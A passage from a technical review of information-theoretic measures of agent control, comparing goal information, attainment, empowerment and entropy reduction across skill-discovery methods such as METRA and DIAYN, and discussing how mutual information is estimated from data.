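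Proposition 6.1 of Modirshanechi and colleagues limits this difference. The first step is to show that goal information equals skill information if the skills have the frequencies with which the goals select them. Splitting the information in two orders, as in the proof of the data-processing inequality, gives

I(G; X) + I(Z; X | G) = I(Z; X) + I(G; X | Z).

The second term on the left is zero because the goal determines the skill. The second term on the right is zero because the goal affects behaviour only through the skill.

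It remains to compare these frequencies with the uniform distribution used in training. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two, and let N_X be the number of values the record can take. If there are no more skills than possible records, then

|I_uniform(Z; X) − I(G; X)| ≤ h(δ) + δ log₂[N_X² (N_X − 1)].

The proof writes skill information as H(X) − H(X | Z) and bounds the change in each term. Changing the skill frequencies changes the distribution of X by at most δ in total variation distance, so H(X) changes by at most h(δ) + δ log₂(N_X − 1). Modirshanechi and colleagues bound the change in H(X | Z) by 2δ log₂ N_X. A bound of δ log₂ N_X is enough, because H(X | Z) is an average over skills of numbers between 0 and log₂ N_X, and moving a probability of δ from some skills to others changes that average by at most δ log₂ N_X.

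The bound is useful when δ is small and the record has few possible values. For a final state with eight possible values and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.17 bits. For a sequence of 50 such states, N_X is as large as 8⁵⁰, and the bound is about 4.6 bits with the same δ. If the agent has only four skills, neither quantity can exceed 2 bits, so the 4.6-bit bound is useless.

A large δ need not mean poor performance either. Suppose a building has eight rooms and an agent has four skills, each of which always reaches a different room. The mapping must also assign skills to the four unreachable rooms. If it assigns the first skill to all four, the goals select that skill five times in eight, and δ is 0.375. The final state then carries 1.55 bits of goal information, compared with 2 bits of skill information. If the mapping instead spreads the unreachable rooms evenly over the skills, δ is zero and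 goal information is 2 bits. Attainment is 50% in both cases.

Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest using δ as a diagnostic, and they doubt that adding skills helps if the goals rarely select them. Achiam and colleagues trained agents on a growing number of skills, adding more whenever the discriminator gave the correct skill a probability of about 86%. A simulated point learned hundreds of distinguishable behaviours this way, but the researchers cautioned that the method might only be dividing the same behaviours more finely.

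Proposition 6.1 also assumes that the agent keeps one skill for the whole episode. The choice of skill may depend on the start state, in which case δ does too. The proposition doesn't cover the many systems in which a controller picks a new skill every few steps.

### Goals that concern only part of the state

A robot's state includes its joint angles and velocities, while its goal may be only a location. If four skills make the robot stand in the same spot with its arm in four different positions, the final state can carry 2 bits of information about which skill it used. When the goals are locations, these skills are no more useful than the four paths to the courtyard, because they all reach the same goal.

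Modirshanechi and colleagues assume that every goal is a complete state. For other goals, they propose measuring I(Z; φ(X)), where φ keeps only the part of the record that matters to the goal. By the data-processing inequality, this can't exceed I(Z; X), and in the example it is zero. They leave the general theory to future work. But their results for exact timing extend directly if φ gives the location and every location is an equally likely goal, because their proofs rely on the agent being at exactly one possible goal at step K, which is as true of locations as of complete states.

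But someone has to choose φ before the tasks are known. VALOR's rough choice is to use only the changes between observations, so an agent earns no reward for standing still in different poses. This didn't prevent trivial differences in general. Achiam and colleagues found that agents in complex environments may distinguish their skills by dividing up a small region of the state space. With a simulated toddler whose state had 335 dimensions, VALOR had learned only 40 behaviours after 15,000 training iterations, and these looked extremely unnatural.

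Other researchers add outside guidance about which differences matter. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) looks for the extra source of structure in five methods built around mutual information. One imitates recorded motion, and another adds rewards for tasks such as climbing. The paper's own method uses competitive games to produce useful movements and mutual information to sort them into distinct skills.

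### Is mutual information the wrong objective?

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) argues that the problem is mutual information itself, because it depends on whether an observer can distinguish two skills but not on how far apart they take the agent. Suppose one skill moves an agent left along a corridor and the other moves it right. The final state gives 1 bit of information about the skill whether the agent moves one step or a hundred, so the agent has no incentive to explore.

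METRA replaces mutual information with a measure based on distance, where the distance between two states is the smallest number of steps from one to the other. It learns a map m that assigns a vector to each state, with neighbouring states at most 1 apart. Each skill is also a vector, z, and the agent's reward for moving from s to s′ is

(m(s′) − m(s)) · z.

In the corridor, let the two skills be +1 and −1, and let m be the position. The average total reward is 1 if the agent moves one step and 100 if it moves a hundred.

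METRA still has to use a record. Without discounting, the rewards add up to (m(S_K) − m(s_0)) · z, so only the final state matters. Park and colleagues derive their objective from this record. The four paths to the courtyard would score zero on average, because m(S_K) is the same for all of them and the skill vectors average to zero. If the agent runs indefinitely and discounts its rewards, then on average

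Σ γᵗ (m(S_t+1) − m(S_t)) = m(S_γ,+) − m(s_0),

with the sum starting at t = 0. The record is then the discounted future state, which suits a persistent goal. Replacing mutual information with a distance therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a record that fits the task.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots and manipulation tasks, mostly with eight random seeds. METRA covered the most ground in most environments. It was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid in various directions from camera images alone. It also did best on all five goal-reaching tasks.

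Zheng and colleagues replied that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success. Their argument begins with how METRA learns its map. The algorithm applies one penalty to all pairs of neighbouring states, so it limits their average squared distance rather than each distance separately. In a simulated four-legged robot, the average settled at 0.988 while individual values varied. Under this looser limit, METRA's objective for the map approximates a lower bound on the information that pairs of successive states give about the skill:

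average of (m(s′) − m(s)) · z − average of log[average over random skills z′ of exp((m(s′) − m(s)) · z′)].

METRA's policy, however, maximises only the first term. Zheng and colleagues prove that this term is a lower bound on

I(S, S′; Z) − I(S, S′; m(S′) − m(S)).

The policy therefore maximises skill information minus the information that the change in the map gives about the pair of states.

Contrastive successor features (CSF) is a simpler method based on this analysis. It learns the map by directly maximising the bound on mutual information and keeps METRA's reward for the policy. Across six tasks with ten random seeds each, CSF performed about as well as METRA overall.

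But restoring the missing term, so that the policy maximised mutual information alone, stopped CSF from discovering skills. Replacing the product of m(s′) − m(s) and z with other formulas also made performance collapse. The results therefore count against the claim that skill learning needs a Wasserstein distance, but they support the criticism made in METRA that mutual information alone gives too little incentive to explore.

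Laskin and colleagues had another explanation for the weak results of earlier methods. They blamed the estimates of mutual information rather than the objective. Their method, CIC, adds an explicit reward for varied transitions and uses skill vectors with 64 dimensions, compared with DIAYN's 16. On 12 benchmark tasks with ten seeds each, CIC scored 79% higher than the next-best skill-learning method. In Park and colleagues' experiments, however, it also failed to explore large parts of the environment.

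Better estimates can't solve the whole problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses DIAYN's exact objective, which combines skill information with a bonus for varied actions, so estimation error plays no part in the result. In the paper's five-state environment, one initial action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works, but every optimal set of skills takes that action at most half the time.

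Researchers still disagree about which approach to use. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) maximises mutual information because of that objective's benchmark results, and uses a form that explicitly rewards visiting varied states. *COLLIE* (2026) repeats the objection that maximising mutual information doesn't encourage exploration and may produce static behaviour.

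### What the experiments have tested

Modirshanechi and colleagues prove their bounds but report no experiments. They advise training on the record that matches the criterion for success, but the published comparisons don't isolate the effect of this choice.

Achiam and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained VALOR, DIAYN and Variational Intrinsic Control with the same basic reinforcement learning algorithm, using 64 skills and three random seeds on several simulated robots. All three methods produced a similar range of movement. DIAYN learned faster, because it gives a reward at every step, and it more often learned to go to a fixed state and stay there. That tendency fits DIAYN's use of single states, but the researchers warned that their results weren't definitive. They measured distances and rotations rather than success at reaching goals, and VALOR differed from the other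 methods in the design of its discriminator as well as in the record its discriminator observed.

When a robot had to find its way through a maze, a controller that used skills from one VALOR run did as well as one trained from scratch and much better than one built on a random network. This suggests the skills were useful, but the test did not compare them with skills trained on another record.

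Zheng and colleagues measured goal-reaching as the fraction of time the agent stayed at the goal. This measure is close to the criterion for a persistent goal, and their record, based on the discounted occupancy, matches it well. They compared CSF with METRA, CIC, DIAYN, DADS and VISR. On a simulated cheetah, all six methods reached goals about equally well. On a humanoid, METRA and CSF did best, with METRA slightly ahead. The methods also differ in their rewards and estimators, so we can't tell from these results how much the record contributed.

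A direct test would train one algorithm several times, changing only the record, and score each version on all three criteria. It would also report δ, to show whether the goals used the skills evenly. Some environments would have to be noisy, because in deterministic ones, including some standard benchmarks, a persistent goal and an opportunity window both favour the shortest path.

Even then, the matching record might not be the better predictor of attainment. The bounds allow one agent to have more goal information than another but lower attainment, so such a result would count against the practical advice without contradicting the theorems.

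## Can goal information be high without control, or control be high without goal information?

A passenger presses the button for the third floor and the lift goes to the fifth, because an electrician has crossed the wires. If every button leads to a different wrong floor, anyone who knows the wiring can still tell which floor the passenger wanted by seeing where the lift stops. So goal information is at its maximum even though attainment is zero.

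Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that faults of this kind leave goal information unchanged. Let p(x | g) be the distribution of the state sequence when the agent pursues g, and let σ be a permutation of the N goals. In the scrambled version, the agent acts as before, but the environment delivers what pursuing σ(g) would have delivered:

p_σ(x | g) = p(x | σ(g)).

Goal information equals H(X) − H(X | G), so it is enough to check these two terms. If all goals are equally likely, then

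p_σ(x) = (1/N) Σ p(x | σ(g)) = (1/N) Σ p(x | g) = p(x),

because a permutation only changes the order of the terms in the sum. H(X) therefore stays the same. H(X | G) is an average over the same N distributions as before, so it also stays the same.

Attainment, however, depends on which distribution goes with which goal. Suppose that pursuing one goal never brought about another before the scramble, and that σ moves every goal. The scramble then reduces the attainment of every goal to zero. The simplest case is the earlier agent that has two equally likely goals, reaches its goal 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both:

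| Interface | Goal information (bits) | Attainment of each goal | Lower bound from attainment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.531 |
| Swapped | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Therefore, no amount of goal information guarantees any level of attainment by itself. Neither does any other statistic that scrambling leaves unchanged, such as how often an observer can guess the goal.

Modirshanechi and colleagues' upper bound on goal information allows conclusions about attainment only for consistent policies, and a scrambled agent's policy is not consistent. To check for consistency, a researcher must know which outcomes count as success for each goal, and goal information doesn't include this.

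Scrambling can change goal information if some goals are more likely than others. Suppose an agent wants A three-quarters of the time and B otherwise. It always reaches A when it wants A, but when it wants B it reaches A or B with equal probability. The final state holds 0.294 bits of goal information. If the two behaviours are swapped, the unreliable one goes with the more common goal, and the figure drops to 0.204 bits. It drops because the outcome is noisy more often, so the drop is not a test of attainment either.

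An agent that knows about a scramble can often undo it. The passenger can learn which button leads to the third floor, and attainment returns to its old value. Skill learning relies on this, because the skills' labels are arbitrary and goals are mapped to skills later. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that relabelling only causes harm when the labels belong to someone else, such as a person an assistant is meant to serve. Relabelling can't fix an agent that falls into a different ditch for each goal. Its final state identifies the goal perfectly, but no reassignment of its behaviours would let it reach any goal.

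### A keyboard with permuted keys

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) met this problem in *First Contact* when designing interfaces for people who can't use ordinary controls. They wanted a program to judge an interface without knowing the user's goal. One possible score is I(U_t; S_{t+1} | S_t), the information that the user's command U_t gives about the next state, given the current state. But a keyboard with randomly permuted keys scores as highly as an ordinary one, since each key still types a different character. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues identify this as a one-step case of their result.

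Reddy and colleagues propose adding I(U_t; S_t), the information that the command gives about the current state. They assume that people who struggle with an interface give noisier commands, which depend less on the situation. The two terms add up to

I(U_t; S_t, S_t+1) = H(U_t) − H(U_t | S_t, S_t+1).

This formula shows a weakness in the remedy. On a keyboard without noise, the new character identifies the key, so the last term is zero and the score is H(U_t) for any layout. Suppose a keyboard has four keys and a text uses them equally often. A perfect typist copying the text gets 2 bits from the added term and 0 from the original one, while someone who hits keys at random gets 0 from the added term and 2 from the original, so both score 2 bits. The score can therefore favour the ordinary layout only if confused users press a narrower range of keys, or if noise makes it hard to recover the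 command from the outcome.

The score did better in practice than this example suggests. Reddy and colleagues applied it to 540,000 time steps of data from earlier studies, in which people typed, moved a simulated robot arm or played a game using different interfaces. The average rank correlation between score and task performance was 0.43. In each of the five tasks, the interface with the highest score also gave the best performance.

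The result depended on the choice of record. In one dataset, an assistant helped people land a simulated spacecraft by ignoring many of their commands, which prevented crashes. The commands had less influence on the next state but more on how the episode ended. The score had a strong negative correlation with performance when the record was the next state, but a positive one when it was the final state. Choosing between the two records requires knowing how soon users want their commands to take effect.

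In another experiment, 12 people steered a cursor with a mouse whose direction the program had rotated by an unknown angle. The program then looked for the angle with the highest score. It usually settled on either no rotation or about 180 degrees, which reverses every movement. People can cope with a reversed mouse by aiming the opposite way, and one participant described doing so. Participants performed much better with the rotations the program chose than with random ones. They also rated their feeling of control higher on average, at 4.92 out of 7 compared with 4.08, but this difference was not statistically significant.

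Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend measuring attainment instead. Attainment falls when someone scrambles the interface, regardless of how users react.

### Influence that no goal uses

An agent can also have a lot of influence and no goal information. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and a board with seven switches. Her goal is to enter one particular room, equally likely to be any of the four. At each of three steps, she can try a door, flip a switch or wait. A robot can enable either the doors or the switches, but not both.

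If the switches work, the person has eight distinct options at each of the three steps: using one of the seven switches or doing nothing. That makes 8³ = 512 possible state sequences, so her empowerment, the most information her actions could carry to the states, is 9 bits. If the doors work, she can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall. That makes 13 possible sequences, so her empowerment is 3.70 bits.

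| What works | Empowerment (bits) | Goal information (bits) | Attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Doors | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

A person who pursues her goal tries the right door at once. If the doors are locked, nothing happens whichever room she wants, so the states hold no information about her goal. A robot that maximised her empowerment would still lock the doors.

With m switches, N rooms and T steps, empowerment is T log₂(m + 1) bits if the switches work and log₂(NT + 1) bits if the doors work. It is higher with working switches whenever m is at least N + 1, and the difference can grow without limit. With 20 switches, four rooms and ten steps, empowerment is 43.9 bits if the switches work and 5.4 bits if the doors work. The person could use the switches to signal which room she wants, but that would raise goal information to 2 bits at most and would not get her out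 of the hall.

This matters because several research groups have proposed assistants that maximise a person's empowerment, or something close to it, to avoid guessing what the person wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that human goals are usually few and coarse compared with what an environment allows. People care whether a room is clean, for example, but not where each speck of dust is. Such an assistant may therefore give people a lot of influence over things nobody cares about.

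Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals. In the simplest version of their alternative, individual power, a person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of her attainment over all goals. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. They prove that individual power is at least as large as one-step empowerment if every outcome is a separate goal and the person always takes the best action. In the room with two doors and 90% reliability, individual power is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.531 bits. In the example with the switches, empowerment is larger because the switch positions are outcomes that are nobody's goal. Empowerment can also be larger if the person chooses actions badly, since this lowers her individual power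 but not her empowerment.

### One outcome that satisfies every goal

A woman leaves home wanting either coffee, a newspaper or an internet connection, with equal probability. The café on the corner has all three, so she always goes there. Her attainment is 100%, but her route is the same whichever she wants, so it carries no goal information.

This doesn't contradict the lower bounds from Fano's inequality, which require that no outcome satisfies two goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another bound for goals that overlap. Let P be the probability that the agent satisfies the goal it is pursuing, and let K be the average number of goals that a state sequence satisfies, whether the agent was pursuing them or not. Then

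I(G; S_1:K) ≥ P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)],

where the subscript in S_1:K is still the number of steps.

The proof uses a more general form of the data-processing inequality. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over pairs of a goal and a sequence. In the first, the sequence comes from pursuing the goal. In the second, the goal and sequence are independent. Replacing each pair with a yes or no, according to whether the sequence satisfies the goal, can't increase the divergence. The probability of "yes" is P under the first distribution and K/N under the second, and the right side of the bound is the divergence between the two resulting yes-or-no distributions.

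At the café, P is 1 and K equals N, so the bound is zero. If the café has no internet connection, the woman goes to a library when she needs one. The library offers only the connection, so K is (2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 5/3, and the bound is log₂(9/5) ≈ 0.85 bits. The goal information is 0.92 bits. If each goal required a different place, the bound and the goal information would both be 1.58 bits. Attainment is perfect in all three cases, so the increase comes only from different goals requiring different outcomes.

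The café example can't arise in the setting of Modirshanechi and colleagues, because every goal there is a single state. This assumption suits a robot that has to reach particular places, but many human goals overlap.

### A thermostat with one setting

Perhaps the most serious objection to equating goal information with control is that an agent with only one goal can have perfect control and zero goal information. Suppose a room is equally likely to be at any whole number of degrees from 15 to 22, and a thermostat whose only goal is 18 degrees always brings it there. H(G) is zero, so goal information is zero for any record. Goal sensitivity is also zero, since there is no other goal to compare with. Adding a second goal makes little difference if it is rare. If the thermostat's goal is 18 degrees on 99% of days and 16 degrees on the others, goal information can't exceed 0.081 bits.

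Goal information measures how well behaviour distinguishes between different goals, which a thermostat with one setting doesn't need to do. A defender of goal information could reply that one should test the thermostat by turning its dial. With eight equally likely settings, the final temperature would carry 3 bits of information about the setting, which fits the informal idea that an agent is in control if changing its intentions changes what happens. But gluing the dial at 18 degrees would remove all 3 bits without making the thermostat any worse at keeping the room at that temperature.

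Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, measure control in a way that works for a single goal. They reason that a controller should bring a system from many possible states into a few, so they measure the drop in the state's entropy, H(S_0) − H(S_1), where the start state S_0 is random. The thermostat reduces this entropy from 3 bits to zero.

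Their main theorem, which they first stated in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), is

H(S_0) − H(S_1) ≤ D + I(S_0; A).

I(S_0; A) is the information that the controller's action A carries about the start state, so it measures how much the controller uses its sensors. D is the largest drop in entropy that any fixed action could cause from any starting distribution. Opening a window for long enough brings a room to the outside temperature whatever its starting temperature, so D is large even though the action requires no measurement. Heating or cooling the room by a fixed number of degrees shifts every possible starting temperature equally and leaves the entropy unchanged. If these are the only available actions, D is zero, and the thermostat needs 3 bits of information about the room to remove 3 bits of entropy.

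The proof treats a controller with sensors as a collection of controllers without them. Once the action is a, the start state has the distribution p(s_0 | a), and the controller applies a fixed action to it. This can't remove more than D bits, so

H(S_1 | A = a) ≥ H(S_0 | A = a) − D.

Averaging over actions gives H(S_1 | A) ≥ H(S_0 | A) − D. Since H(S_1) is at least H(S_1 | A), it follows that

H(S_0) − H(S_1) ≤ H(S_0) − H(S_0 | A) + D = I(S_0; A) + D.

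D has to cover every starting distribution because a fixed action may remove more entropy from one of the distributions p(s_0 | a) than from the original one.

Touchette and Lloyd show that some simple controllers use all the information they gather. If the thermometer can only tell one pair of neighbouring temperatures from another, such as 15–16 from 17–18, the thermostat gathers 2 bits. It can then remove 2 bits of entropy by bringing the room to one of two neighbouring temperatures. Other controllers waste information. Suppose the temperature and the thermometer's error both follow bell curves, and the temperature's variance is three times that of the error. A thermostat that corrects for the full reading gathers 1 bit but removes only 0.79 bits of entropy. If it applies three-quarters of that correction, it removes 1 bit. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021)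 notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a wider class of convex costs.

Entropy reduction is also a flawed measure of control. A faulty thermostat that brings every room to 5 degrees also removes 3 bits, because entropy doesn't depend on which state is likely. Like goal information, entropy reduction therefore fails to distinguish a working controller from a scrambled one. Entropy reduction can also be zero for an agent with perfect control. In the earlier example, the agent always gets the lamp into the state it wants, but the lamp has 1 bit of entropy before and after because the two goals are equally likely.

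The theorem can still be useful for an agent with several goals if one applies it to each goal separately. As long as the goal is independent of the start state, averaging over goals gives

H(S_0) − H(S_1 | G) ≤ D + I(S_0; A | G).

Since H(S_1 | G) = H(S_1) − I(G; S_1), this becomes

I(G; S_1) ≤ D + I(S_0; A | G) + H(S_1) − H(S_0).

For the lamp, D is zero and the last two terms cancel, so goal information can't exceed I(S_0; A | G), and both equal 1 bit. To put 1 bit of information about its goal into the lamp, the agent has to take in 1 bit of information about the lamp. Goal information measures the flow from the goal to the world, while I(S_0; A | G) measures the flow from the world to the action. An agent in an unpredictable environment may need both.

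### Why some goal information stays hidden

Goal information can fall below its maximum because of the agent or its environment. To separate these causes, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put goals in the same class if the agent's action probabilities are the same for both after every history that could occur. Let Z be the class of the current goal. Z plays the same role as a skill did earlier, since the goal determines Z and affects the states only through Z.

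Let X be the state sequence. Because Z is a function of G, learning G also reveals Z, and

H(G | X) = H(G, Z | X) = H(Z | X) + H(G | Z, X).

Once Z is known, X adds nothing about the goal, so the last term is H(G | Z). The uncertainty that remains about the goal is therefore

H(G | X) = H(G | Z) + H(Z | X).

H(G | Z), or goal-policy aliasing, comes from goals that induce the same behaviour. H(Z | X), or policy-trajectory ambiguity, comes from different behaviours that an observer can't tell apart by their outcomes. Goal information also can't exceed H(Z). If a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, the states can hold at most 1 bit of goal information.

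The woman who always goes to the café has 1.58 bits of aliasing and no ambiguity. The person behind locked doors has 2 bits of ambiguity and no aliasing, because she tries a different door for each goal but none of them opens. The thermostat with one setting has neither, since it has no goal entropy. The lift passenger also has neither, whether or not the wires are crossed.

Aliasing is harmless if one outcome satisfies all the goals in a class, as at the café, but harmful if the goals require different actions. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive a compressed code instead of the goal itself. In its example, an agent on a number line can move one step left or right, and the code gives only the distance to the goal. The agent can calculate exactly how many steps remain, but the code is the same for a goal one step to the left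 and a goal one step to the right, so the agent behaves the same way for both. If the two are equally likely, its next position holds no goal information, and it reaches its goal at that step only half the time.

Hyeon and colleagues call a code E action-sufficient if I(A; G | S, E) = 0, meaning that once the state S and the code E are known, the goal G adds no information about the optimal action A. Codes learned to predict future reward need not meet this condition. In simulated tasks with cubes, agents that used such codes succeeded much less often than agents that learned their codes together with their actions. Both groups received correct intermediate goals, so bad planning can't explain the difference.

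### How often the measures disagree

The examples so far are extreme by design. The 1,000 random environments described earlier, with five outcomes and eight actions, are more ordinary. In them, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal information 0.497 bits, and the lower bound from attainment 0.274 bits.

Most of the 2.32 bits of goal entropy stayed hidden, mainly because of noise in the environment. The ambiguity from this noise accounted for 1.687 bits on average, and aliasing for 0.138 bits. Aliasing, where the same action was best for at least two goals, occurred in about a third of the states. When a single pair of goals shared an action, the loss was 0.4 bits, because two of the five goals were then 1 bit harder to identify.

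Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then ranked the 50 states of each environment by each measure. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of states that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Measures | Average τ | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal information | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal information and lower bound from attainment | 0.619 | 41.8% |
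| Empowerment and lower bound from attainment | 0.581 | not reported |

A τ of 0.751 means that the measures ranked about 88% of pairs in the same order. The researchers describe agreement on the best state as close to a coin flip, although two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. Disagreements were usually small, and the state with the most goal information was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

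The measures agreed less in larger problems. With three outcomes and four actions, τ was 0.863 between empowerment and goal information, and 0.693 between goal information and the lower bound. With eight outcomes and 12 actions, τ fell to 0.700 and 0.556. Making the outcomes of each action more predictable raised both values of τ.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that their setup favours agreement. Every outcome is a possible goal, so empowerment can't count irrelevant outcomes as it does with the board of switches. Each outcome also satisfies the goal of the same name, so there are no crossed wires. Introducing either problem could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The environments contain no outcomes that satisfy several goals and no agents with a single goal. Even in this setup, an assistant that chose the state with the highest empowerment would have missed the state with the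 most goal information in 42% of environments.

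## Does the ordering survive when the information is estimated from data?

The data-processing inequality ranks the true values of goal information. Researchers rarely know the underlying probabilities, so they have to estimate these values from a limited number of recorded episodes. Depending on the method, the estimates can exaggerate the differences between records or put the records in the wrong order.

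### Counting episodes

The simplest method is to count how often each goal occurs with each value of the record and use these frequencies as the probabilities in the formula for mutual information. This plug-in estimate tends to be too high. *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve* explains why for recordings of nerve cells. Applied to goals, the explanation is that limited data make the estimates of both H(X) and H(X | G) too low. The error is larger for H(X | G), because each goal has only a share of the episodes, so the difference between them, which is the mutual information, is too high.

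If an agent ignores its goal, the true value is zero. With N goals, N_X possible values of the record and n episodes, the plug-in estimate is on average about

(N − 1)(N_X − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits.

This follows from a standard test of independence. The estimate multiplied by 2n ln 2 approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with mean (N − 1)(N_X − 1). Simulations in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* also show that the bias shrinks with more samples and grows with more possible values.

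Suppose an agent has four equally likely goals but ignores them. It wanders among ten states for five steps, and every state is equally likely at each step. After 1,000 episodes, the estimated information between the goal and the final state is about 27/1,386 ≈ 0.02 bits.

There are 100,000 possible state sequences, so nearly every sequence in the data occurs only once. A sequence that occurs once appears with only one goal and so seems to identify it, which pushes the estimate to about 1.99 bits out of a possible 2. The formula would give an impossible 216 bits, but it does not apply here because it requires many more episodes than combinations of goal and record.

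In this example, estimating from counts exaggerates the gap between the two records but can't reverse their order. The plug-in estimate is the exact mutual information for the observed frequencies, and the data-processing inequality holds for any probabilities. So if a researcher uses the same episodes for both records, the estimate for the final state never exceeds the estimate for the sequence. Finding the estimates in the right order is therefore no evidence that they are accurate.

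A common correction is to shuffle the goals among the episodes, recompute the estimate and subtract the result from the original. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* describes 100 such shuffles for each cell. The researchers counted a cell as informative only if its real value exceeded all the shuffled values.

The subtraction works for the wandering agent, but it can reverse the order for others. Suppose a second agent also wanders for four steps, then enters a state that it uses only for its current goal. The average results, in bits, are:

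| Agent and record | True value | Plug-in estimate | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders throughout: final state | 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Wanders throughout: state sequence | 0 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Ends in a state for its goal: final state | 2 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Ends in a state for its goal: state sequence | 2 | 2.00 | 0.02 |

Nearly all of the second agent's sequences remain unique after shuffling, so the subtraction removes nearly all the real information. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* warns of such severe underestimates. The error is smaller when the record has few possible values. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, which sorts neural responses into four bins, reports only a slight underestimate when the true information is high.

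Two other corrections in the toolbox were accurate with about three trials per stimulus for each possible response, while uncorrected counting needed about 100. At three trials per response, a researcher would need 30 episodes per goal for the ten final states and 300,000 per goal for the 100,000 sequences.

### Learned decoders

A decoder is a model that sees a record x and gives each goal a probability, q(g | x), like the discriminators in skill learning. Unlike a table of counts, it can apply what it has learned from one sequence to similar ones. The lower bound that those discriminators provide, known as the Barber–Agakov bound, also holds for goals:

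I(G; X) ≥ H(G) + average log₂ q(G | X).

It is easy to use with assigned goals, because the researcher chose the prior and therefore knows H(G).

The average has to come from episodes that the decoder did not see in training. A decoder that has memorised the wandering agent's 1,000 sequences can score nearly 2 bits on them, even though the true information is zero. If it gives one arbitrary goal a probability of 97% and the others 1% each on new episodes, it scores about −3 bits on those, which is a valid lower bound but too low to be useful.

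The score on new episodes still has some sampling error. If the decoder gives every goal a probability of at least 1%, each episode contributes between −6.64 and 0 bits to the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, subtracting 0.26 bits from the score on 1,000 new episodes gives a lower bound with 95% confidence.

Learned decoders can also reverse the order. Suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be the left or right room. It enters one of the two rooms at random at each of the first four steps, then enters its goal room at step 5. A decoder that sees the final state can score 1 bit. A second decoder receives the whole sequence but uses only the number of visits to the left room. It can score at most 0.17 bits, because the four random visits add noise to the count. The sequence therefore scores lower than the final state, although both contain 1 bit about the goal.

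More data wouldn't help, because the second decoder ignores the order of the visits. A simple remedy is to include the endpoint decoder among the candidates for the sequence. The best sequence decoder then does at least as well as the best endpoint decoder, apart from sampling error.

### Testing estimators against the inequality

If goals are as complex as images, H(G) itself may be hard to compute. Many estimators avoid this by training a network to distinguish real pairs of goal and record from mismatched ones. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proposed three tests for such methods:

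- The estimate should be zero for independent variables.
- Processing a variable should not raise the estimate, and adding a summary of a variable to the variable itself should leave it about the same.
- Two independent copies of a pair of variables should give twice the estimate for one.

The data-processing test estimates the information shared between an image and its top rows, then repeats the estimate after duplicating the image and adding a second copy of the top rows with three fewer rows. These additions contain no new information, so the estimate should not change. The estimators CPC and SMILE did well on both handwritten digits and small photographs. MINE did poorly on the digits, and a method based on generative models did poorly on the photographs.

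No method passed all three tests. CPC, SMILE and MINE failed to double their estimates for two independent images, while the generative method doubled its estimate almost exactly but failed the independence test.

Song and Ermon trace some of these problems to sampling. For MINE and a related method, NWJ, the variance of an estimate from a large batch of n samples is at least about (2^I − 1)/n in squared nats, where I is the true information in bits. This lower bound is 3/n at 2 bits and 1,023/n at 10 bits. CPC has low variance, but its estimate can't exceed log₂ n bits. With a batch of 64, the most it could give is 6 bits, both for a final state that holds 6 bits and for a sequence that holds 10.

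Researchers can run the data-processing test on goal information by adding a second copy of the final state to the sequence and checking that the estimate stays the same. An accurate estimator must pass, but passing doesn't prove that an estimator is accurate, since one that always returned zero would satisfy all three conditions.

Newer estimators do better. *MMG* (2025) reports that its diffusion-based method passed all three tests on handwritten digits. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies CPC and compares estimators on artificial data, images and text whose true mutual information ranges from 2 to 10 bits. With batches of 64, the modified CPC estimator followed the true values most closely.

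*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) found "no universal winner" among three families of estimators. Methods based on nearest neighbours did better than trained classifiers such as MINE when there were few dimensions. Generative methods did best when the mutual information was large, but tended to overestimate it when they had few samples. If a researcher uses one method for final states and another for trajectories, the difference between the estimates may therefore come from the methods rather than the records.

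Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, add a check for unreliable estimates. They divide the data into one to ten equal parts and estimate the information in each part. If the average estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, they extrapolate to infinite data. If it doesn't, they recommend reporting that the estimate has failed.

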